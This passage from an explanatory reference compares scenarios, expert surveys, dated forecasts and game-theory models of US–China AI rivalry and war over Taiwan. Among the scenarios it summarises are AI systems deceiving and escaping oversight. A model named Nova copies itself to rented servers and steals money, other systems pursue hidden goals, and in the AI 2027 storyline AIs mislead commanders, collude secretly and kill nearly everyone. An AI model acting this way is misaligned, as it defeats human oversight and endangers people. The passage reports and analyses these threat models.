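However, the phases depend on governments being able to tell when AGI has arrived. If it comes gradually or in secret, they may not know which phase they are in. China could then attack to stop a breakthrough that was still years away, or fail to notice one that had already happened. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether the greatest risks lie in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

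It is also unclear whether China is trying to build AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. If that is right, Sullivan and Feldman's question of whether China is racing does not yet have a clear yes-or-no answer.

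### A race that ends at Taiwan

The Centre for Future Generations' set contains the most detailed account of a war among the four. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five storylines that begin in mid-2025, each with two endings. The storylines differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several control development (Centre for Future Generations, *The future of AI*).

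In "Arms Race", American intelligence finds evidence in 2025 that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029. The next year, an American company shows officials a model that finds unknown security holes in widely used software. The President secretly combines the three leading laboratories into a government project, and China responds by merging its own AI companies into a consortium that stops publishing model weights. In 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of American models with help from an insider. China uses the stolen models to speed up the training of its own, but doesn't put them directly into its weapons, since it fears their training data was poisoned.

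In February 2028, a US cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and delays the Chinese project by a month. China's president now fears that superhuman AI will soon let the United States intercept Chinese missiles or disable them before launch. In July he proposes that both countries pause military AI development and ties the offer to China's actions in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it could not verify a pause.

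In the ending called "Hot War", Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated most of their command systems, so they retaliate within seconds, with little human oversight. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. When China hits American data centers that support military operations, the United States strikes Chinese ones and warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike. In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States offers concessions, both sides pause some military AI programs, and outside auditors move into data centers and chip factories.

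The other four storylines focus less on war. In "Plateau", progress stalls and defense analysts decide that AI won't give either side a decisive edge. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate the market while chip controls hold China back. In "Diplomacy", a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The alarm eventually leads Washington and Beijing to restrict the release of more capable models, but both continue military work in secret. In "Take-off", AI systems take over AI research and both governments back their leading companies. In one ending, the systems turn out to have been pursuing hidden goals.

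These storylines have dates, so readers can already check parts of them. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026, but in August of that year Stokes still described progress as steady. Progress could still level off later, even if the scenario has the date wrong.

It is also easy to overestimate how likely a detailed story is, for the reason Tetlock's experiments suggest. "Hot War" requires at least five events: a secret American project, a successful theft, open sabotage, a failed offer of a pause and an invasion. If each had a 50 percent chance given the events before it (an invented figure), the chain would have a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A war over Taiwan is more likely than this particular war because it could begin in many other ways.

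### What Chinese authors assume

Comparable public scenario sets by Chinese authors are hard to find. The closest thing to a long-range view is a single forecast by Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) expects the two countries to keep their intense competition under control. He thinks direct war will become less likely, while rivalry over AI and other digital technology grows. By his own count, 82.3 percent of his previous set of predictions, which ran to 2023, were accurate.

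Qi Haotian's *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025) also uses a matrix, sorting relations between countries over AI by how large the risks are and how easily people can identify them. The four resulting types are regulation and control, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious isolation. Unlike the American matrices, in which only one box can come true, Qi's matrix applies to separate fields, such as military modernization, nuclear risk and green industry, so two countries could be racing in one field while they work together in another.

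Cai Cuihong of Fudan University reaches a similar view from the economic side. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), Cai rejects the idea that a rising power and an established one are bound to clash, and expects "symbiotic competition", in which shared supply chains, common risks and contacts between researchers restrain conflict. In "Arms Race", Özcan and colleagues treat the same supply chains as a possible cause of war, because control of chips gives each side a way to hurt the other.

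Several Chinese authors also doubt that the contest is a race to AGI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University contrasts an American path that concentrates resources on ever stronger models with a Chinese one that spreads computing power, data and applications through the whole economy. Lu says that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which makes translations ambiguous. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. That plan would make sense in Sullivan and Feldman's World Seven but not in their World One.

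Chinese military writing can be much closer to the American scenarios. In January 2025 the PLA's official newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) of China's National Defense University. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They expect AGI to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against, so that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". They also think AGI would spread more easily than nuclear technology, and that countries that are behind might rush immature weapons into battle.

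Rong and Hu also see a problem for deterrence. An AGI weapon frightens an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire it, but giving the machine that authority lets it decide who lives and dies. They insist that AI must stay under human control but don't resolve this problem. Treating the article as PLA doctrine would be a mistake, since its English translator found no visible follow-up and later PLA writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement.

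Chinese authors also tend to locate the danger in American behavior. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argue that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones, making preemptive nuclear strikes and an arms race more likely. They want China to build up its own AI forces while promoting global rules. RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" describes much of the same mechanism and differs mainly on who should show restraint. An American lead also sets off its crisis, but China decides to escalate.

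In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries more about accidents, arguing that when trust is low, one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao proposes small steps, such as joint exercises on AI failures and a way for the two governments to communicate about incidents, instead of a grand agreement.

These works are limited evidence of what Chinese planners think. Editors at the PLA's newspaper check articles against military and party positions, and scholars who publish in China also work under political constraints. A Chinese counterpart to "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which Beijing starts a war because it is losing, would be hard to publish even if planners had written one.

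### The futures grouped under five trajectories

A trajectory is a path the competition could take. The table sorts the published futures under five of them:

- **One-sided lead:** one state, alone or with allies, gains a large and lasting military advantage from AI.
- **Two-sided race:** both states stay near the frontier and compete with few limits.
- **Adoption contest:** rivals copy advances quickly, and the advantage goes to the military that uses them better.
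- **Managed rivalry:** competition continues within limits or communication channels that both states observe.
- **Breakdown:** war, an AI disaster or the spread of AI to other actors takes events out of both states' control.

The grouping is this reference's own, and the groups can overlap.

| Trajectory | Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | Sullivan and Feldman | CNAS | Özcan and colleagues | Chinese authors |
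| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided lead | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage | Worlds Two and Six | one state has AGI | Big AI | – |
| Two-sided race | Cold War 2 | Worlds One and Five | both pursue AGI; one is on the cusp; both have it | Arms Race, up to mid-2028 | Ding and Jiang |
| Adoption contest | – | Worlds Four, Seven and Eight | – | Plateau (with a calm ending) | Lu; Di |
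| Managed rivalry | The Corked Bottle | – | – | Diplomacy; Arms Race (Multipolar World) | Yan; Cai; Xiao |
| Breakdown | The Wild Frontier; The AGI Coup; Mushroom Cloud Computing | World Three | – | Plateau (with a cybercrime wave); Arms Race (Hot War); Take-off (Loss of Control) | Rong and Hu |

Some of the placements are debatable. World One is a race, but it could end in a one-sided lead if one country reached superintelligence well before the other. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads because it adopts AI faster, so the scenario could also count as an adoption contest. "Big AI" gives American companies a commercial lead whose military value is uncertain. Qi's matrix is missing because its four types can coexist.

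The empty cells partly reflect how each study was designed. Pavel and colleagues include no pure adoption contest because they wanted extreme outcomes from AGI, and slow competition over procurement and training is not extreme. Sullivan and Feldman include no managed rivalry because they treat cooperation as a policy Washington might choose within a world. They discuss an agreement on mutual restraint in Worlds One and Three, but expect it to be fragile or hard to enforce. The number of entries in a row is not a measure of how likely that trajectory is.

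### Where the scenarios agree

Chips are central to the RAND, Foreign Affairs and Centre for Future Generations scenario sets. Export controls help determine who leads in "The New '90s", "Big AI" and World One. In "Arms Race" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", they also make China feel trapped. If both effects are real, export controls protect an American lead but also raise the risk of war.

The authors also agree that neither side can easily verify limits on AI. In "The Corked Bottle", the treaty has patchy inspections, and in "Arms Race", the United States turns down a pause because it could not be verified. Sullivan and Feldman doubt that restraint would last for the same reason. American and Chinese writers also expect fear of what AI might do to matter as much as what it can do. Pavel and colleagues suggest that beliefs about AGI could drive a conflict more than its actual capabilities,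 while Rong and Hu expect militaries to overestimate an enemy's AGI because nobody has experience with it.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent authors, because these authors read one another and draw on the same small group of AI experts. Pavel and colleagues, for example, cite the storyline "AI 2027" as earlier work in the field. Some authors also have a stake in the conclusions. Sullivan was national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, while the Biden administration was tightening chip controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, comes from a company that competes with Chinese laboratories.

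### What the scenarios leave out

Allies appear in many of these futures but rarely make decisions about war. In "Hot War", missiles hit American bases in Japan and the Philippines, but neither country's government decides anything. Japan could refuse to let American aircraft use its bases, which might matter more to a war over Taiwan than a year's lead in AI. Europe gets more attention. Özcan and colleagues give it a part in every storyline, and RAND Europe (2025) examined whether it is ready for AGI, but its main role is in regulation, research and inspections. Taiwan appears mostly as the site of chip factories.

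No scenario is mainly about a military that buys good AI and then fails to use it, though the possibility comes up. Stokes warns that efforts to turn AGI into power may fail. In "Diplomacy", an AI system for logistics and targeting keeps recommending strategies that benefit the company that made it, but American auditors catch the problem during trials. A fuller scenario would have commanders rely on such a system in a war, or ignore its sound advice because they had stopped trusting it. This gap is serious if Paul Scharre is right that adoption decides who benefits from AI.

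The largest omission from these scenarios is a war over Taiwan that AI does not cause. Özcan and colleagues describe a war in 2028, before superhuman AI exists, but China's fear of American AI drives it. A war could just as well begin with a collision at sea or a political crisis in Taipei, and the PLA is under orders to be ready by 2027. Both sides would fight with the AI they had already deployed. Such a war would probably destroy or cut off the factories that make the most advanced chips, which could slow AGI development in the United States, whoever won.

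## Expert surveys and dated predictions

A scenario author can describe a war or an arms race without saying how likely it is. A survey counts how many experts expect an event, and readers can check a dated prediction later. But if 40 percent of experts expect a war, the probability of war is not necessarily 40 percent, and a carefully researched story with a date for every event can still be very unlikely to come true.

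### CFR's survey on AI in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from only two or three actors being able to build frontier systems to dozens being able to.

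The answers cluster toward the two ends. Only 10 percent fall between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, so an average would describe a future that few respondents expected. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the two groups probably disagree about the technology. One group expects "scaling laws" to hold, meaning that larger models trained with more data and computing power keep getting better. Frontier AI would then remain too expensive for most countries. The other group expects new methods or chips to make it much cheaper. This is a plausible guess, but CFR did not ask respondents about scaling laws.

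There was much more agreement about rules. A second slider measured how coherent the international governance of AI would be. In the published results, 0 stands for a separate system in each major country and 100 for common rules with enforcement. On this scale, more than 80 percent of respondents were below 50, and the mean was 32. Together the two sliders make a matrix of four worlds:

| | A few actors can build frontier AI | Dozens can |
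| --- | --- | --- |
| **Common rules** | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| **Separate rules** | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |

More than 80 percent of respondents therefore expect one of the two worlds in the bottom row. Fragmented Multipolarity resembles an adoption contest, or a breakdown if the dozens of actors include armed groups. Contested Hegemony could be either a two-sided race or a one-sided lead, because the slider counts actors regardless of nationality. Three American companies would count as concentration, as would two American companies and one Chinese. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has a separate question whose options include a US–China duopoly and dominance by either country, but Brandt and Segal do not discuss the answers.

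### What CFR's experts expect from a conflict

CFR also asked how certain events, including "military conflict or acute crisis between the U.S. and China", would change the two estimates if they happened within three years. 53 percent said such a conflict or crisis would concentrate AI capability, and the same share said it would make governance more fragmented. Brandt and Segal found the result on capability somewhat surprising, since the two countries already compete fiercely. They suggest that a conflict would lead both governments to invest more in AI and guard it more closely.

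The wording covers two very different events, and the 53 percent may include people who were thinking of either. A naval standoff that ended after a week would leave Taiwan's chip factories running, and both governments might react as Brandt and Segal describe. A war that destroyed the factories could also leave fewer actors at the frontier, but the reason would be that the others had run out of chips.

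Respondents thought binding international rules would most likely come from an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which a conflict would rule out. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, as it does at first in RAND's "The Corked Bottle".

The question most directly about war was whether "AI integration into military systems" makes great-power conflict more or less likely by 2035. Respondents believed it makes such conflict more likely, but Brandt and Segal's summary gives no percentage, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. Brandt and Segal list several dangers, including loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and hurried decisions that lead to mistakes. These resemble the four sources of escalation that respondents had to rank in the next question, so the experts may have picked them from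 a list instead of thinking of them unprompted.

Of the 362 respondents, 237 completed every section and 119 stopped after the first two, before reaching the questions on military AI.

### Who answered

CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent were in East Asia and the Pacific. About 230 people answered the personal questions, so the 3 percent is roughly seven people for a region that includes China, Taiwan and Japan. The survey is good evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment expects, but almost no evidence of what Chinese experts expect.

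The 46–54 split depends heavily on who happened to reply, because expectations differed by age. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older, and only 32 percent of this group expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of respondents aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Counting only respondents aged 35 to 64 would have reversed the majority, with about 57 percent expecting concentration, though younger respondents aren't necessarily right.

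On a five-point scale, 73 percent of respondents gave themselves one of the top two scores for knowledge of international relations, and 39 percent did so for AI. The lower figure for AI matters most for the question about concentration, which depends partly on how much it will cost to train a model nine years from now.

### The Atlantic Council on world war and Taiwan

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asks experts every year what they expect over the next decade. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2025), in *Welcome to 2035*, report that 40 percent of 357 respondents expected another world war by 2035, which the survey defined as a war on several fronts among great powers. For the newer edition, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 people in November and December 2025. Some of the answers barely changed in a year and others changed a lot:

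| Share who expect, within about ten years | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| another world war | 40% | more than 40% |
| a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force | 65% | 70% |
| the use of a nuclear weapon | 48% | 22% |
| the United States to lead in military power | 71% | nearly 75% |
| the United States to lead in technological innovation | 58% | 47% |

The fall in expected nuclear use most likely reflects a change in the survey, because a world war would raise the risk of nuclear use and the share who expected such a war did not fall. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) notes that some questions differ slightly from year to year. The respondents, drawn from the organization's own network, also differ. These changes also make the five-point rise on Taiwan weak evidence that an attack has become more likely, although the figure has now risen twice, from 50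 percent two surveys earlier.

In the newer edition, 43 percent of those who expected a world war thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. They made up only about one in six of all respondents, while 70 percent of all respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. Many of the 70 percent must think that an attack on Taiwan would stay limited, perhaps because the United States would not fight or would lose quickly. At least four in ten respondents expected both an attack and continued American military superiority. Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence officer at the Atlantic Council, takes this as a sign that experts do not think superior forces are enough to deter Beijing.

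In the survey's newer edition, 58 percent of respondents expected that by 2036 there would be AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities at any task. But Aylward and colleagues do not report whether the people who expect AGI are also the ones who expect war, so the survey is not evidence that experts think AI makes a world war more likely.

### Shares, probabilities and crowd forecasts

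A yes-or-no survey question doesn't measure how sure people are. If every expert put the chance of a world war at 45 percent, all of them would answer no and the result would be 0 percent, but if they all put it at 55 percent, the result would be 100 percent. In the summer of 2024 the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow put the probability of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent. Aylward and colleagues cite this as a similar worry, but anyone who shared his estimate would have to answer no to their question.

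CFR avoids part of this problem in a separate annual survey, which asks experts to rate thirty possible conflicts by their likelihood and their effect on American interests. Respondents can therefore rate a war as unlikely but very dangerous, a view they couldn't express in a yes-or-no answer.

Crowd forecasts estimate the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. On a forecasting site, many people submit estimates, and the site combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 6 cents suggests a probability of about 6 percent. These forecasts change as news arrives.

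The wording of forecasting questions matters a great deal for Taiwan. China could land troops on the main island, blockade it, or seize Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan holds a few miles from the Chinese coast. A question about an "invasion" might cover only a landing, while one about "military action" could cover all three. Two groups of forecasters could then give probabilities of 3 and 12 percent (invented figures) without disagreeing. Questions about the AI gap between the US and China have a similar problem. The easiest ones to settle compare public models on a benchmark, but this leaves out secret models and how well each military uses the AI it has.

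Market prices can also understate the probability of a distant war, because a contract ties up traders' money for years. A trader who is certain that an event will happen in ten years, and who could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, should pay at most 68 cents for a contract that pays $1, unless the market pays interest. Traders may also doubt that anyone would pay them after a war between nuclear powers.

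There is no accepted method for estimating the probability of a military crisis driven by AI, and surveying more forecasters does not provide one. An engineer can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of its parts, which are known from past failures of similar parts. An analyst estimating the risk of a crisis from a false alarm over the Taiwan Strait would need the rate of false alarms, the chance that a commander acts on one and the chance that the other side then escalates. Nobody has good data on any of these for two militaries that rely on modern AI. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

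### An Army study of intelligentized warfare in 2035

Some military analysts attach probabilities to judgments about AI and war. Five officers at the US Army War College did so in *Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023), a group project for their master's degrees. An intelligence official at the Army's training command had asked them what intelligentized warfare will look like in 2035 and what skills leaders will need to win. Over eight months, they interviewed experts, read open sources and used the nominal group technique, in which members of a group write down ideas separately before discussing and ranking them.

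They expect intelligentized warfare to become "techno-sentient warfare", in which networks of machines communicate, adapt and make complex decisions with little human input. The word "sentient" refers to this autonomy and doesn't imply that the machines are conscious. Each main finding has a probability range:

| Finding | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced militaries use techno-sentient warfare by 2035 | 71–85% |
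| Autonomous drone swarms cause a revolution in military affairs by 2035 | 86–99% |
| Gene-edited, technologically enhanced soldiers transform small special operations units by 2035 | 71–85% |
| AGI does not arrive until 2040 at the earliest | 46–55% |
| Wars between two techno-sentient militaries are wars of attrition | 86–99% |

The last finding matters most for the United States and China. The officers reason that when both armies use AI to decide and adapt faster, the war speeds up but neither side gains a decisive advantage. Special forces with the same technology could keep fighting even after heavy losses. Quick victories would come against countries with older methods, as when Azerbaijan's drones helped defeat Armenia in 44 days in 2020. An American planner who believed this would buy large stocks of ammunition and replacement drones and worry less about a lead of a few months in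 AI.

They also expect competition to push people out of decisions. Once one military lets machines fire without human approval, its rivals may have to follow, because a person cannot react to a swarm in time. The team found that all seven mentions of trust in the Army's list of 199 skills and behaviors were about trusting people, although the officers think leaders will also need to judge when to trust a machine.

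The probability ranges look more exact than they are. Nobody could say on 31 December 2035 whether "techno-sentient warfare" had arrived, because there is no test for it. The claim about soldiers is far too confident. For it to come true, armies would have to edit soldiers' genes safely, early enough for those soldiers to serve, and with enough benefit to change how small units fight, all within twelve years of the study. The officers rated their confidence in the analysis as "moderate". The study's reasoning about attrition is more useful than its percentages.

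### AI 2027: the US–China steps

A dated storyline is a different kind of prediction because it commits its authors to an order of events. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time up to the ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

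The main characters are a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Much of the story is about AI research inside OpenBrain, but it includes a clear sequence of steps between the two governments:

| Date in the story | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | China's leader commits fully to the AI race, starts to nationalize AI research and builds a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. |
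| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy slows adoption. |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. |
| August 2027 | Washington tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers. Chinese proposals for arms control lead nowhere. |
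| September–October 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest AI is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI. |

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader offers major concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is ahead. In 2028 OpenBrain's AI persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both militaries accept less human control and build huge robot forces. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one. The agreement is really a bargain between the AIs, and in 2030 their successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

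In the AI Futures Project's summary of its "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. It builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. China's AI is also superintelligent but weaker, and it does not share its makers' goals. The United States secures that AI's cooperation by promising it resources in deep space.

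Neither ending includes a US–China war, although officials in the story consider an invasion of Taiwan and strikes on data centers. The race ending is a two-sided race that turns into a breakdown, and the slowdown ending is closest to a one-sided lead. In both, a lead of months in AI research matters more than fleets or missiles. The Army officers would disagree, at least about any AI short of superintelligence, since they expect two advanced militaries to wear each other down. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that the slow adoption of 2026 ends once AI is good enough to persuade generals to use it. If Paul Scharre is right about how slowly institutions change, the military part of the story would take years longer than the research part.

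### Grading the steps so far

Two of the steps in the table were due by December 2026. The one about the Pentagon has proved largely accurate. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos for cyber work much like that in the story, and adoption elsewhere has been slow. Unlike in the story, Pete Hegseth's order to adopt commercial AI was very public, and a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use slowed adoption alongside ordinary bureaucracy.

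The prediction that China's leader will commit fully to the race and begin to nationalize AI research has much less support. It is hard to reconcile with Jacob Stokes's judgment that AGI is not yet the "North Star" of China's AI community. The prediction may be early or wrong about what Beijing wants. The theft of model weights is not predicted to happen until February 2027.

AI Futures Project has also moved away from the idea of a single American leader. In its story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain competes with two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. This would give the Pentagon more than one supplier and Chinese spies more than one target.

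Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have graded it most thoroughly. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75 percent. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

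A slower pace would delay the story's later events. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the same progress would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The theft, which depends on China wanting a particular model, would move from February 2027 to about February 2028.

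These grades cover AI companies and their products, and the 2025 part of the story has almost nothing about armed forces. A forecaster can be good at extending trends in revenue and test scores and still be wrong about what China's leader will do. But an earlier storyline that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted sweeping American controls on AI chip exports, which is some evidence that the authors can also predict what governments will do.

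### The forecasts since April 2025

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving) were later. For example, in an invented forecast with a probability of 20 percent for 2027, 15 for 2028, 10 each for 2029 and 2030, and 45 for later or never, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and a co-author admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the earlier year partly because it "would be annoying to change".

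In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

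The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

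Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. By this measure, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed the speed-up from AI as behind the scenario.

The revision also exposes a weakness in their model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4 percent. The forecasters were still looking for the cause when they published. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, all much earlier than most military plans assume.

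Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and maybe the weights as well. Their scenario places this theft in February 2027. An American lead might then last only until Chinese companies found enough chips to use what China's spies had stolen.

A defense planner who followed every forecast update would have moved the expected date of the danger several years later in December 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Ships and bombers take longer to build than the time between those updates. The planner could still use the predicted order of events, for example by securing model weights before the most capable models exist, which makes sense whether the theft comes in 2027 or 2030.

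### Why a detailed story is less likely than it feels

Each step in *AI 2027* follows plausibly from the one before, and this makes the whole story persuasive. But the story comes true only if every step does. The race ending needs at least these ten:

1. China merges its AI research into one national effort.
2. Chinese spies steal a leading American model.
3. American cyberattacks fail to stop DeepCent.
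4. AI takes over most AI research.
5. The American AI develops goals of its own.
6. Officials see warning signs and continue.
7. The United States refuses a pause.
8. Both militaries hand control to AI.
9. The two AIs strike a secret bargain.
10. Nobody discovers the bargain in time.

If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With 90 percent for each step, it would be about 35 percent. If nine steps have an 80 percent chance and one has only 20 percent, the total falls below 3 percent. Requiring each step to happen by its predicted date lowers the probability further.

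Readers tend to find a story that explains why China steals the model more believable than a statement that China steals it, although the story cannot be more likely, since its explanation could also be wrong. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it can inflate probability estimates much as scenario work did in Tetlock's experiments.

This argument weakens the story much more than its conclusion, because AI could escape human control without any theft or Chinese national project. If the first three steps turn out not to matter, seven remain, and their combined probability is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. Dismissing the danger because the plot is unlikely is therefore a mistake, as is believing the plot because it is vivid.

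### What the authors say such stories are for

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede most of this. They call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war that began in 2027. They still think it is worth trying, for the same reason that the US military runs war games about Taiwan. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed and change their minds about what was likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says they wrote the scenario because they saw no good ones that tried to follow events all the way through.

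Kokotajlo and colleagues also want critics to be able to prove them wrong, and they offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. A claim that China will steal a model in February 2027 can be proved wrong by the end of that month, unlike a warning that AI "may destabilize" the US–China relationship. This is a good defense of concrete predictions, and they have graded their own work in public. It is a weaker defense of the later years, because they say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than beyond that, and nearly all the military events come later.

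*AI 2027* is presented as an attempt at accuracy, not a recommendation, but in July 2026 its authors published recommendations too. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the major powers to make a deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that spreads development over perhaps a decade. If the scenario frightened the two governments into such a deal, its later predictions would fail because the governments had believed them.

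## Game theory and deterrence theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can show which assumptions produce a US–China race. A modeler has to write down what each government gains from racing and check whether a rational government would choose it, while a scenario writer can make both governments race for the sake of the plot. Game theory can't show how likely a race is, because nobody can measure what each government would gain or lose.

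### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for military AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, since both have spent heavily and neither is ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Racing also risks a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system or starting a war by mistake, which costs each country D points. The probability of disaster is zero if both restrain, 0.1 if one races and 0.3 if both do. All these numbers are invented. Subtracting the expected cost of disaster gives this table, with the American payoff first:

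| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −0.1D, 4 − 0.1D |
| **United States races** | 4 − 0.1D, −0.1D | 1 − 0.3D, 1 − 0.3D |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 − 0.1D by racing and 3 by holding back, so racing is better when D is below 10. If China races, the United States gets 1 − 0.3D by racing and −0.1D by holding back, so racing is better when D is below 5. China's calculation is the same.

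When D is below 5, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 2, for example, each gets 0.4 points instead of 3.

When D is between 5 and 10, the game becomes chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If D is 8, a country that races alone gets 3.2, slightly more than it would get from mutual restraint. But if its rival is already racing, it does better to stay out (−0.8) than to join in (−1.4). Each country wants to be the one that races, so each benefits from committing early and visibly, for instance by signing data center contracts it cannot cancel, but there is a danger that both will commit at once.

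Above 10, restraint is the best choice for both, whatever the other does, and they don't need a treaty to achieve it.

Beliefs about D matter as much as its true value. If Washington puts D at 4 and Beijing puts it at 8, and each knows the other's view, Washington will race and Beijing will do best to hold back. The government that worries less about disaster gets the outcome it prefers, so both have a reason to sound less worried than they are. Pete Hegseth's instruction that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" would fit a government that thinks D is low, or one that wants its rival to believe it thinks so.

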